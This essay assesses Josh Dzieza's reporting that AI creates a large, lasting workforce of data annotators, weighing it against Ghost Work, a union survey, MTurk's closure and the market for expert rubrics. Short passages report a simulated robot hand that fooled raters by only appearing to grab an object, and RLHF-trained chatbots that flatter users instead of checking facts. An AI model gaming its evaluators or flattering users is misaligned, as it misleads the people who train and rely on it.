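# Josh Dzieza's argument that AI creates new human labor

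## What Dzieza argued in "AI Is a Lot of Work"

Josh Dzieza is a features writer at The Verge, an American technology news site he joined in 2014. He covers technology and business, often from the workers' perspective. He won a Loeb Award, a prize for business journalism, for a 2021 feature about delivery workers.

*AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) is about jobs that AI had created. The Verge published it online on June 20, 2023, and it also ran in New York magazine's issue of June 19 to July 2. ChatGPT had been released about seven months earlier, and much of the public discussion of AI and work concerned the jobs that chatbots might take over. Dzieza argued that AI developers depend on a very large workforce, mostly out of public view, to prepare the data from which AI systems learn. He also argued that although particular tasks end, AI will go on needing human annotators overall. This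 permanence claim is much harder to establish than the existence of the workforce.

### Annotation and the companies that sell it

Annotation is the human work of sorting, labeling, rating or writing the data an AI system learns from. Dzieza opens with a man he calls Joe, a 30-year-old graduate in Nairobi who labeled video for self-driving cars. Joe marked every vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, frame by frame and from every camera angle. A clip of several seconds took him eight hours and earned him about $10. People who do such work through online platforms call it "tasking" and call themselves taskers.

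AI developers buy much of their annotation from data vendors, which recruit taskers and sell the annotations they produce. Some vendors, such as Joe's early employer CloudFactory, run offices that resemble call centers. Others run open platforms where anyone can pick up small jobs, as Amazon's Mechanical Turk did. In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race* (2026) discusses that platform's end. Scale AI, a Silicon Valley vendor whose customers included OpenAI and the US military, fell between these two models. Anyone could register, but taskers had to pass exams and training courses, and their work was monitored. Scale recruited them through a site called Remotasks, and neither company's website mentioned the other. Joe had trained hundreds of people for Remotasks without knowing who owned it. According to Dzieza's industry sources, customers insist on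 secrecy because annotation orders reveal what a developer is building. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, who did their fieldwork before Dzieza did his, call paid work hidden behind seemingly automated services "ghost work".

Dzieza signed up for Remotasks and chose a project that turned out to be labeling clothes in social-media photos. He was told to label real items that real people can wear, which looked simple. The qualifying test then showed him a picture of a magazine with photos of women in dresses. He reasoned that nobody can wear a photograph, so he left the dresses unlabeled and got the answer wrong. Clothes reflected in a mirror also had to be labeled. By the time he reached the paid work, the instructions filled 43 printed pages. Taskers were to label leggings but not tights, and costumes but not armor. They were not to label towels, even when someone was wearing one.

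The manual is long because image-recognition models learn from patterns of pixels, and a shirt and its reflection have much the same pixels. If taskers label the shirts and skip the reflections, the model receives contradictory examples and performs badly. The engineer then sends the vendor another rule, the taskers find another odd case, and the manual gets longer. Milagros Miceli, who studies data work at the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, told Dzieza that confusing instructions are common across the industry. Much of the taskers' skill is in suspending ordinary judgment, which several of them described to him as thinking like a robot.

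### Rating a chatbot's answers

Chatbots need a different kind of annotation. A woman in Texas whom Dzieza calls Anna answered a generic listing for online work, passed a Remotasks exam and joined a chat group of 1,500 people working on a project code-named Dolphin. She later discovered that she was training Sparrow, a chatbot from Google DeepMind. She talks to it all day for about $14 an hour plus bonuses. Each time she writes something, Sparrow produces two answers and she picks the better one, judging accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness. Often both answers are bad, and she still has to choose one and explain why in writing. When that happens, she can also write a better answer herself, and she does so about half the time.

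Her choices feed a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paid writers first produce examples of the behavior that engineers want, such as questions with correct answers, program descriptions with working code, and requests for help with a crime followed by polite refusals. Engineers train the chatbot on these examples. Raters such as Anna then compare the chatbot's answers, and once there are enough comparisons, engineers train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. RLHF therefore already automates part of annotation, because the second model uses a limited number of human judgments to replace many more that people would otherwise have to make.

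In this way the chatbot learns what raters approve of, and raters can approve of things that are false. Dzieza recounts an early experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind in which a virtual robot hand learned to wiggle between an object and the raters so that it only appeared to grab the object. Raters also disagree with one another. OpenAI researchers who trained a model to summarize text agreed only 60 percent of the time that a summary was good. Because careless rating does damage, careful rating is worth paying for. A comparison of the kind Anna makes sold for about $1, an expert's rating could cost $50 or more, and one engineer told Dzieza of paying up to $300 for a sample Socratic dialogue.

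### Interviews without a headcount

Dzieza spent six months talking to more than two dozen taskers around the world, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared the platforms would drop them. He also interviewed vendors' executives, former Scale employees, engineers and academics. In NPR's *Behind the secretive work of the many, many humans helping to train AI* (2023), he explained that his own tasks went beyond clothes to labeling traffic cones and chatting with chatbots. Scale eventually banned his account, presumably because he had disguised his location to see what taskers in other countries saw, and he lost his earnings of about $1.50.

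Dzieza's reporting is good evidence that these practices exist but much weaker evidence of how common they are. He used the clothing manual himself and went through the unpaid training. But the two dozen people who agreed to talk to him were not a random sample of taskers, and an outsider could not easily draw one because the vendors keep their lists private. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic did not comment when he asked how many people annotate for them, where they live or what they earn. The article therefore cannot give a typical wage or the size of the workforce.

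The article contains one global estimate, which Dzieza attributes to a recent Google Research paper, of "millions" of workers with the potential to become "billions". He does not name the paper, but the wording matches *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022), which draws on interviews with 25 annotators in India, along with ten industry managers and twelve engineers. The study did not count the workforce, and its conclusion gives no citation for the statement that annotation firms "hire millions of workers, and set to grow in billions". Its introduction refers to thousands of workers and a market on course for $4.1 billion by 2024, so the "billions" may well be dollars. A forecast of billions of annotators is hard to believe, since the whole world has fewer than four billion workers. *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and Wang, 2023), a later paper that Ding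 Wang co-wrote, again refers to "thousands of annotation workers".

The figure of "millions" could still be right. Dzieza told NPR that he had heard it a lot and that people called it safe. Edwin Chen, the head of the vendor Surge AI, put his company's pool of workers at 100,000. *Discipline and Label*, a 2024 paper on the theory and history of annotation, attributes the lack of reliable estimates to proprietary statistics. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) put the number of "earning opportunities" in the United States at 200,000 for 2024, after allowing for people who work on several platforms. However, Scale AI hosts that report, and an earning opportunity may be far less than a full-time job. *AI Is a Lot of Work* was a finalist for a technology-reporting prize, and its awards entry describes "a deliberately hidden workforce of millions" without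 qualifying the number.

Dzieza drew his pay figures from interviews and job listings. Taskers said Remotasks paid an average of $5 to $10 an hour when it first arrived in Kenya. By the beginning of 2023, the Kenyans he spoke with were earning $1 to $3. Taskers in the United States generally earned $10 to $25 on Remotasks, and those he met who worked for Surge earned $15 to $30. Scale said its economists weigh skills and the local cost of living to keep pay fair. Former employees said pay was closer to surge pricing, with rates that depend on how many taskers are available and how fast the customer wants the data.

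Hourly rates also overstate what people take home. Taskers spend unpaid hours on instructions and courses, do a dozen tasks, and then see the project end. Victor, who began tasking as a student in Nairobi, woke about every three hours at night to check for work, and once labeled elbows, knees and heads in photographs of crowds for 36 hours without a break. Engineers and vendors say the work is irregular because AI developers' needs keep changing. A developer may want thousands of taskers for months, then a few hundred, then a dozen specialists, then thousands again.

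### Why he expects the work to last

Dzieza writes that many engineers regard annotation as a passing inconvenience. They collect labels as cheaply as they can, train the model and, if it works, no longer need the annotators. Sonam Jindal of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, described this as the general perception in the industry but disagreed with it because she sees annotation as infrastructure.

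Dzieza's own objection is that AI systems tend to fail on edge cases, situations that their training data represents poorly. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a street. By his account, the software could avoid cyclists and pedestrians but could not interpret a person walking a bike. As companies put AI to work in more places, he reasons, the systems will meet more edge cases, and more people will have to sort them out. As evidence, he cites maintenance work he found under way in 2023, when people were labeling food so that smart refrigerators would recognize new packaging, checking security cameras before an alarm sounded, and identifying corn for autonomous tractors. Among the taskers he interviewed, as many did this kind of mundane work as trained advanced chatbots.

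Dzieza also claims that annotation "is always getting automated" and that each time this happens, demand rises for newer and more sophisticated kinds. He stated this most plainly in Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human* (2023). Without this claim, edge cases would only show that a given kind of annotation tapers off slowly. Once image-recognition systems mastered cats and dogs, self-driving cars became conceivable, and they required far more detailed labels from far more people. Chatbots followed a similar course. Anyone could spot the gibberish of early language models, but catching a fluent falsehood may take an expert. Google's launch of its assistant Bard, for example, included a false statement about the James Webb Space Telescope. Most of Dzieza's argument depends on the claim about new demand, which generalizes from a few episodes and doesn't guarantee that the newer kind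 of annotation will employ as many people as the older one did.

Dzieza expects AI to break work into fragments. Erik Duhaime, who runs a medical annotation company, gave him a hypothetical example from radiology in which an AI system can spot cancer only in one type of image from one type of machine. A person checks that it receives the right images, and perhaps another checks its findings before a second system writes the report. Dzieza compares AI to the typewriter, which removed the drudgery of handwriting but generated so much correspondence and paperwork that offices filled with clerks, accountants and typists. Workers might keep their jobs but find them "more alien, more isolating, more tedious". Dzieza does not mention that computers later eliminated most typists' jobs, so new technology can also eliminate the occupations that earlier technology created.

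In the interviews, Dzieza was sometimes firmer than in the article and sometimes more tentative. He told NPR that a future in which AI needs no mass workforce is "very far off", because a changing world makes old training data obsolete. On Marketplace two days later, he said only that "there's a world in which" better AI needs more people, and left open how long the work would last and what it would pay.

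### What "not going anywhere" could mean

The boldest wording is in the subtitle, "a vast tasker underclass is emerging — and not going anywhere". Neither "underclass" nor "not going anywhere" appears in the body of the article. Magazine editors often write subtitles, so the wording may not be Dzieza's. It fits the Kenyan taskers better than it fits Lewis, an interviewee who often made around $30 an hour devising scenarios to trick chatbots and found the work "satisfying and stimulating".

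Dzieza's reporting is consistent with the claim that annotation is "not going anywhere" only if that means total demand for annotation will last. His reporting contradicts the idea that demand for a particular kind of task, such as drawing boxes around motorcycles, will last, or that someone who does annotation today can expect to keep the job.

Annotation work can be insecure. In 2019 Joe quadrupled his income by running boot camps for Remotasks, with 50 new recruits every two weeks. In late 2022 his students began to find their task queues empty, and he then learned by email that the camps in Kenya were closing. Colleagues told him that the work was going to Nepal, India and the Philippines. He rented an office and looked for contracts of his own, and when Dzieza last reported on him he had one full-time employee, down from two. Salaried annotators do not seem much safer. Managers interviewed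 by Wang and colleagues said that annotators typically stay for 12 to 18 months.

Particular tasks do not last. Joe's boot camps had taught people to sort clothing and draw boxes around motorcycles. By May 2023 the best-paying work was in the United States, where Scale was advertising for people to teach law to AI at $45 an hour and poetry at $25. Joe lost his camps because a vendor moved, so his case is better evidence of relocation than of automation. But Dzieza says in the same passage that developers constantly automate tasks and then need new types of data.

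Whether total demand for human work lasts depends on how fast AI use grows and how fast the work needed per use falls. Suppose an AI system requires ten hours of human work per thousand uses and handles a million uses a year, for a total of 10,000 hours. If better models cut the work per use by 90 percent, use must grow tenfold to keep the total unchanged. Twentyfold growth would double the total, while fivefold growth would halve it. If the cut were 99 percent, use would have to grow a hundredfold to keep the total unchanged. Dzieza gives no figures for either rate, and the spread of AI alone doesn't show that demand will last.

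The sum is simplified. A label can serve every later use of a model, so human hours may depend on the number of new situations rather than the number of uses, which would make the claim that the labor is permanent harder to sustain. But the sum also leaves out new kinds of annotation, which Dzieza thinks will keep appearing and which would support the claim.

Dzieza had already described a case in which a company's growth created more work than its robots saved. It appeared in "How hard will the robots make us work?", his February 2020 Verge feature about software that manages workers, which Basic Income Today reposted as *The robots are here, they're working in management*. In 2014, Amazon began using robots to carry shelves to warehouse workers. The robots were so efficient that the company needed more people in other roles and built more warehouses, and by 2020 it employed almost three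 times as many full-time warehouse workers as before. Employees called the new job of unloading the shelves one of the most grueling in the building. Amazon's sales were also growing for many other reasons, so the robots cannot account for all of the hiring.

### The dissent he reports

Early in 2023 Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, predicted on Twitter that AI labs would soon spend as many billions of dollars on human data as on computing power. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the need for data would decrease as AI improved. Neither was neutral, since Wang sold data and Altman bought it. Wang's prediction was also about spending on annotation, which could rise while the number of taskers fell if developers replaced many people at $2 an hour with a few specialists at $50. That possibility became more pressing once vendors such as Mercor were hiring professionals to write rubrics,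 detailed checklists for scoring a model's answers.

Dzieza acknowledges that automation was advancing as he wrote. Anthropic, Meta and others had sharply reduced the human annotation needed to guide their models, and some developers were using GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to generate training data. He counters with a paper which found that models trained in that way may copy GPT-4's authoritative style with even less accuracy. That finding concerned the models of 2023 and is weak evidence about training on output from better ones. Taskers were automating the work as well. One Kenyan, who ran several accounts in several countries, had ChatGPT rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria. He finished $10 tasks in minutes and got high marks for quality.

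Chen, whose company sells human feedback, doubted that the need for it would ever end. He told Dzieza that people will always have to monitor AI systems because the systems are so alien, and pointed out that GPT-4 could write convincing prose but could not pick out the adjectives in it. He allowed for one exception, that models might become better than humans at everything, "in which case, you reach your utopia and who cares?" His claim that the need is permanent therefore depends on people still doing something better than the models, and on developers paying them to do it.

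## Field research on ghost work by Gray and Suri

Four years before Dzieza's feature appeared, the Microsoft researchers Gray and Suri (2019) argued in *Ghost Work* that attempts to automate work keep creating new work for people. Their book draws on much more fieldwork than Dzieza could do in six months. Mary Gray is an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri is a computer scientist who had run behavioral experiments through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) for years without learning much about the participants, because the platform hid them from him. Some others who hired such workers replied, "Why would I want to know that!?" when Gray asked what they knew about them.

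### Five years and four platforms

The study began in 2013 and lasted five years. Gray, Suri and their team interviewed more than 200 people in the United States and India, which had the two largest pools of on-demand workers, and watched many of them work at home. They also collected tens of thousands of survey responses and ran dozens of behavioral experiments. The surveys helped them judge which of the habits they had seen in person were typical.

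Gray and Suri studied four platforms. MTurk is an open market for small online tasks, and the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) is Microsoft's internal equivalent. Workers at LeadGenius, a start-up, find sales leads for businesses. Amara, a nonprofit, captions and translates videos. Gray and Suri believe their conclusions hold across the on-demand economy because these platforms are so different. Four cases are limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially as Gray and Suri present LeadGenius and Amara as examples of how companies can treat workers better. Both also worked for Microsoft.

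### How software hires a person

Programs communicate through an application programming interface, or API, which defines the instructions a program accepts and what each one does. MTurk's API let programmers write instructions that hire people. A program posts a task, someone accepts it and sends back an answer, and the program checks the answer and pays for it. The service looks automated to the customer.

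Gray and Suri's main illustration is a scene they imagined after spending time with online workers. It involves an identity check that Uber introduced in 2016. Sam, a driver in Chicago, shaves off his beard, so his morning selfie no longer matches the photo on file. Uber's software flags his account and sends the two pictures to CrowdFlower, a platform for hiring online workers. Ayesha, a woman in Hyderabad, India, accepts the task and compares the eyes and dimples while a timer runs down. She clicks "okay", and Sam picks up his passenger. If she had run out of time, or a reviewer had rejected her answer, she would have earned nothing. By Gray and Suri's figures, exchanges of this kind decide one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or about 13,000 a day.

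The book also covers annotation. Justin, a stay-at-home father, labeled pictures of couches for search engines, which need at least a few hundred labeled examples to recognize a "camelback couch". He had to look up the term because he had never heard of it. Dzieza wrote mostly about work like Justin's. Ayesha's work, standing in for software while it is running, may last for different reasons. A labeled picture can be useful to a search engine for years, but Uber needs new identity checks every day. Demand for her work therefore grows with the number of rides, unless the software comes to handle more of the checks itself.

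### The paradox and the word "always"

Gray and Suri define the "last mile" as the gap between what a person can do and what a computer can do. Workers help close it for one task by labeling data and correcting errors, and engineers then move on to a harder task that again requires people. One of the book's examples is content moderation, which means deciding which posts a website should remove. Demand grew only after the web became mainstream, when social media companies had more material than their filters could handle. The people they hired improved the filters, which still need human help.

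Gray and Suri draw two conclusions from this. The first is that nobody can be sure the last mile will ever be completed, because the finish line moves as people think of new uses for AI. They call this the paradox of automation's last mile. The second, in the next paragraph, is the stronger claim that "the desire to eliminate human labor always generates new tasks for humans".

The milder version only expresses uncertainty and is easy to accept, but "always" needs much more support. Gray and Suri offer some history, such as the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, which in the late 1800s paid farm families to make shirt trimmings too delicate for the machines. Such cases show that the pattern is old, but they can't rule out exceptions. Gray and Suri's explanation of why people remain necessary also fits some tasks better than others. They contrast Go, which has fixed rules and a clear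 winner, with real tasks such as choosing a wedding venue or amending a tax return. People will always disagree about the best venue, but a tax return usually has a correct answer, so it is a weaker example of work that software can't take over.

Even if automation always generates new tasks, we can infer little from that about the amount of work. Suppose a company automates 1,000 hours of photo checking a week, then hires someone for 20 hours a week to check the photos the software can't handle. Automation has generated a new task, but human work has fallen by 980 hours a week.

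Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, give a framework for weighing the work people lose to automation against the work they gain from new tasks. They treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or to capital, such as machines and software. Automation moves tasks from people to capital (the displacement effect), and new tasks in which people have a comparative advantage bring work back (the reinstatement effect). In this framework, automation always reduces labor's share of the value produced and may reduce the demand for labor, while new tasks always raise both. The new tasks may not match the old ones in number or pay. When they applied the framework to the United States, they attributed three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

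New work has nonetheless been plentiful over the long run. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by the economist David Autor and colleagues that about three in five US jobs in 2018 had titles that were new since 1940. Estimates for individual decades conflict. In Autor's data, titles added during the previous decade accounted for 3.8 percent of labor in 1990 and 11.4 percent in 2000. Another economist, Lin, used a different catalog of titles and found that the share fell over the same period, from 8.2 to 4.4 percent. A new job title may also have nothing to do with automation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) is suitably cautious, saying only that reinstatement "can offset" displacement.

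Ghost work is a good example of reinstatement, and it supports Dzieza's observation that new kinds of annotation replace old ones. It doesn't establish his claim that annotation work is permanent, because that claim is about the total amount of work.

### Pay, unpaid work and the 20 million

According to the *Ghost Work* reader's guide, only 4 percent of MTurk workers earn more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) reports the same figure, based on records of 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, though that result depends on how one counts unpaid time, such as hours spent searching for tasks or doing work that the buyer then rejects. The average buyer paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying buyers posted far more of the work.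 These figures cover only MTurk, and Dzieza's American taskers generally earned much more on Remotasks.

*Ghost Work* is not entirely consistent about pay. Gray and Suri write that experienced workers can earn about as much per hour as they would in an entry-level service job. Yet Joan, who lives in Houston and has years of practice on MTurk, makes roughly $40 in a ten-hour day. Low dollar pay buys more in India, where Kumuda, whose biggest source of income is MTurk, makes about $350 a month and is the highest earner in her town.

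The guide also reports that 30 percent of people doing ghost work had gone unpaid for work they performed, based on a national survey Gray and Suri ran with the Pew Research Center in 2016. Elsewhere it describes the 30 percent as "gig workers", a much broader group, who had gone unpaid "at least once". The finding doesn't mean that 30 percent of the work went unpaid. Ordinary freelancers may not fare better, since 71 percent of those in a 2015 Freelancers Union survey had struggled to collect a payment at some point in their careers. Gray and Suri answer that most freelancers at least have someone to call, while a person on a platform may be dealing only with software.

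The largest number in *Ghost Work* is the least useful for counting people who train AI. Gray and Suri write that Pew's best estimate of the number of people in ghost work is around 20 million. Pew Research Center's *Gig Work, Online Selling and Home Sharing* (2016) found that 8 percent of US adults had earned money in the previous year by taking on a job or task through a digital platform, a category that includes driving for ride-hailing services as well as online tasks. The reader's guide acknowledges that the 20 million worked "either offline or on", but other accounts tend to omit this qualification. A photo caption in Jacobin's *The Ghost Workers in the Machine* (2021) gives 20 million as the number of Americans who had earned money in ghost work. A Kirkus review quoted on the *Ghost Work* website describes the 20 million as "worldwide".

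The number of accounts on a platform is a poor measure of its workforce, because most people who join do very little there. Gray and Suri divide workers into experimentalists, who try a few tasks and often leave; regulars, who put in some hours when they can; and the always-on, who treat the work as a full-time job. Roughly 20 percent of workers do 80 percent of the work. Amara's on-demand team had more than 3,000 members but paid an average of only 350 people a month. Platforms still benefit from idle accounts, which make it look as though plenty of workers are available. This is a reason to be cautious about vendors' own numbers, including the pool of 100,000 workers that Surge AI's chief executive mentioned to Dzieza.

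### What workers value

Gray and Suri describe on-demand work as "neither inherently good nor bad". It becomes ghost work, in their view, when companies hide the people who do it and fail to value them. They used 1,729 survey responses to find out why people did the work. Depending on the platform, between 46 and 71 percent said money was their main reason. The rest mostly wanted to gain experience, use their free time or be their own boss. People with other sources of income were more likely to give such reasons, so the freedom that workers praise depends partly on having other income.

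Some workers had few alternatives. Lakshya, a mechanical engineer in Delhi, lost the use of his legs in an accident and spent at least a year looking for a job before he turned to UHRS, where nobody could see his disability. Anonymity allows buyers to forget that he is a person, but it also makes it harder for them to discriminate against him. Asra, who has an engineering degree and looks after two children in Hyderabad, first said that she worked for money. She later added that she liked being part of something and that "my office is my home".

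Dzieza also found satisfied workers, but he says much less about what people get out of the work. The two accounts otherwise have a lot in common. Both describe companies that deliberately hide labor, engineers who keep finding harder tasks for people to do, and workers who help one another. Gray and Suri met people who swapped tips about good tasks and kept each other awake while they waited for new ones. Both subtitles include the word "underclass." Dzieza's 2023 feature does not cite Gray and Suri. The Verge published an interview with Gray, *How Silicon Valley’s successes are fueled by an underclass of ‘ghost workers’*, in 2019, but sharing an outlet is poor evidence that he drew on her research.

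### A union's survey of American data workers

Gray and Suri did their fieldwork before chatbots became a big source of annotation work. A newer survey covers people who rate chatbots' answers, search raters and content moderators. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, conducted it with the advocacy group TechEquity between April and July 2025 and announced the results that September (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025).

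AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on 160 survey responses and 15 interviews. Respondents named 28 vendors as employers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. They reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for this time. At the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week reduce the effective wage to about $13.60 an hour, and eight reduce it to about $11.80.

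Independent contractors reported earning around $21 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees. But 56 percent of the contractors had trained without pay, and the wage figure comes from only 21 people. The report also gives inconsistent figures for the contractors' share of respondents, 23 percent in one passage and 19 percent in another.

The larger problem is that the respondents were volunteers. The organizers tested the questionnaire on union members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks. The introduction to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* listed supporting organizations trying to "build worker power" as one of the survey's purposes. Workers with grievances had more reason to respond, so the survey probably overstates dissatisfaction. The pay figures could be too high or too low, depending on which vendors' workers heard about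 the survey. A sample of 160 volunteers is therefore too weak to support the report's conclusion that poor conditions are "widespread" in American data work.

WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes another method, used by a European team led by Ter Hoeven. The team posted a short survey as a task on several platforms, and more than 5,000 people completed it. This method reaches workers who have never heard of a union, but it overrepresents those who spend the most time on the platforms.

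The union's involvement does not easily explain some of the American answers. Respondents liked working remotely at hours that suited them, as many of Gray and Suri's interviewees did, and 34 percent reported a disability. Their median time with their current employer was one year. Just over half believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 percent thought they were training it to replace their own, so this second group does not expect its current tasks to last.

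### Remedies and an economic objection

Gray and Suri think that better rules could turn ghost work into decent work. They want workers to be able to collaborate and to take their reputations from one platform to another. They also call for benefits that don't depend on a full-time job, and for penalties when companies misclassify workers or fail to pay them. They cite LeadGenius, which set a minimum wage and promoted some workers to full-time jobs, as evidence that platforms can afford to do better. Matt Bodie's main complaint in his Jotwell review, *Ghosts in the Shell* (2019), is that Gray and Suri call for a new legal definition of employment without saying much about what it should be.

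Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, makes an economic objection in Mind Matters' *Book Review*. He points out that Gray and Suri complain both about fierce competition for tasks and about the obstacles that keep people in poorer countries from joining. Removing the obstacles would bring in more workers and make the competition worse, which he thinks they are unaware of.

That last charge is unfair, since the book explains that buyers can usually find someone willing to work for less, which lowers pay for everyone. But Bartlett is right that easier entry would add to the downward pressure on pay. Gray responded to arguments of this kind at a bookstore event covered by Harvard Law School, saying "we need to stop thinking that this is a market problem". She sees the treatment of workers as a political and moral question. Even so, anyone who wants to raise pay has to consider whether buyers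 would then purchase less work.

A better reply is that buyers have unusual power in this market. According to the reader's guide, 10 percent of the buyers on MTurk post 98 to 99 percent of the tasks. When a few buyers dominate a market, they can hold pay below what the work is worth to them, and a minimum wage can then raise pay without reducing the amount of work. The guide doesn't give the number of companies in that 10 percent, so MTurk may be more competitive than the figure suggests. Google's search raters provide some encouraging evidence. By the union's account, their pay rose from as little as $10 an hour to $14 in 2023 after a campaign. People were still doing the job in 2025, though some of those surveyed mentioned layoffs. Buyers can also move the work abroad, as Remotasks seems to have done when it closed Joe's boot camps in Kenya.

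## Whether the work lasts: later reporting and the market for training data

Amazon (2026) permanently closed MTurk, the best known of the four platforms that Gray and Suri studied, on September 30, after 21 years. The closure looks like evidence against Dzieza's claim that AI will continue to need annotators. MTurk sold work that was easy for people and hard for machines, and The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) argues that such work is no longer hard for machines. In 2023, researchers in Switzerland found that up to 46 percent of MTurk workers were using AI models to do their tasks.

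But competition may explain the closure just as well. Krista Pawloski, who joined MTurk in 2008 and later became an organizer among its workers, writes in In These Times that Amazon had neglected the platform for years while Appen, Mercor, Prolific and others took its business. She says some insurance and travel companies still relied on MTurk when Amazon announced the closure, and they had 35 days to find a replacement. A platform can evidently close while its customers still want the work done. The claim that the work will last depends on how much human work AI developers buy in total, and since 2023 they have changed what they buy.

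### From ratings to rubrics

RLHF made chatbots fluent by rewarding answers that human raters preferred, but by 2025 developers were running into its limits. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), a December feature in The Verge by Dzieza and his colleague Hayden Field, explains that preferences are a crude signal. A model may learn to tell users they have made an excellent point, which is easier than learning to check facts against reliable sources. When developers hired experts as raters, the answers often only sounded more expert.

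Developers had more success with reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. In the board game Go, the score is whether the model wins. Code is nearly as easy to score because it either runs or doesn't, although code that runs can still be ugly and inefficient. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 became good at mathematics and programming this way. A legal brief has no such test, since its quality depends on the client, the court and what the lawyer is trying to achieve. AI developers therefore began paying professionals to write rubrics for scoring work in their own fields.

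In an example that OpenAI published in a medical benchmark, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbor. The rubric has 19 criteria, including whether the model tells the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. If all 19 counted equally, an answer that met 12 would score 63 percent, and one that also told the user to find a defibrillator would score 68 percent. Training can then favor the second answer for that specific improvement, whereas a rater like Anna could only say that she preferred it. The whole benchmark has nearly 50,000 criteria.

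Developers also train models in simplified copies of software, called training environments, where a model learns to click through a task and receives a score. Some environments copy well-known products such as Salesforce, and others imitate one company's internal systems. Sending an email, for instance, involves opening a browser, starting a message and typing it, and a developer may want to check each step.

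*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature that The Verge and New York magazine published in March 2026, describes other jobs that have emerged alongside rubric writing. Some people write "stumpers", requests that make a model fail. Others write the ideal answer, or write the reasoning behind it as a chatbot's internal monologue. Mercor also assembles teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants who pretend to work at an invented company and produce a hundred or more emails, slide decks and forecasts. A second team then uses those documents to try to stump a model. Workers don't know how many other people are on such a project, but team names like Management Consulting World No. 133 suggest hundreds or more.

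All of this takes a lot of skilled labor, though perhaps fewer people than the spending suggests. Rubric writers told Dzieza and Field that spending ten hours or more on one rubric is not unusual, and people in the industry said developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for one training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or about 500 people working full time for a year. Stumpers, ideal answers and reviews would add to that, but even ten times as much work would equal 5,000 full-time jobs, far below the "millions" of workers in Dzieza's 2023 article. Many more than 5,000 people might share those hours, since most projects are short. Developers can also reuse a rubric, because a model can apply its criteria to any number of answers.

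### A growing market with unstable sellers

Nobody publishes reliable figures for what AI developers spend on training data, but investors and industry insiders gave Dzieza and Field rough estimates of over $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. The vendors were growing quickly. Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million for Scale AI. Handshake, a job site for students and graduates, started selling expert data in early 2025 and was earning at a rate of $150 million a year by November.

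Mercor grew fastest. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 as a staffing agency that used AI to interview software engineers. It moved into training data after Scale asked it for 1,200 engineers in early 2024. In September 2025 its chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced $500 million in annualized revenue. Annualized revenue is a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so a fast-growing company's actual revenue for the year is much lower. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (2026) reports gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025, which implies about $360 million for 2025.

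The growth seems to have continued. In November, Foody announced that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of a year earlier (*Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, 2026). Later that month, Osawa reported that the company planned to open an office in Asia and sell to Chinese AI developers (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, 2026).

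About 91 percent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Those companies spent roughly $560 million with Mercor in six months, more than it earned from all its customers in 2025. Some of that growth may have been business that other vendors lost. In June 2025 Meta took a 49 percent stake in Scale and hired its chief executive. Rival developers left Scale because they no longer trusted it to be neutral, and demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight.

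Scale nevertheless told Dzieza and Field that its data business had grown every month since the deal. Chen of Surge said developers were still buying the older kinds of data alongside the new ones. Vendors have an interest in saying such things, but several were growing at once, which would be hard to explain if they were only taking customers from one another. The evidence that total spending grew is good up to late 2025, but for 2026 it depends mostly on Mercor.

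One vendor's fortunes reveal little about the market. The value of Appen, an Australian annotation company, fell 97 percent while the industry expanded, from the equivalent of $4.3 billion in August 2020 to less than $130 million by December 2025. Five clients had supplied 80 percent of its revenue, so losing any of them did serious damage. Mercor has a similar weakness. *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

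### Why revenue is a poor measure of work

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to Qiezi's account of documents The Information obtained. Those payments come to about $410 million for the first half of 2026. At $50 an hour, that would buy about 8 million hours of work, or 8,000 people working full time for six months. At $20 an hour, it would employ about 20,000 people for the same period. Because the hours depend on the pay rate, revenue alone can't show whether they rose or fell.

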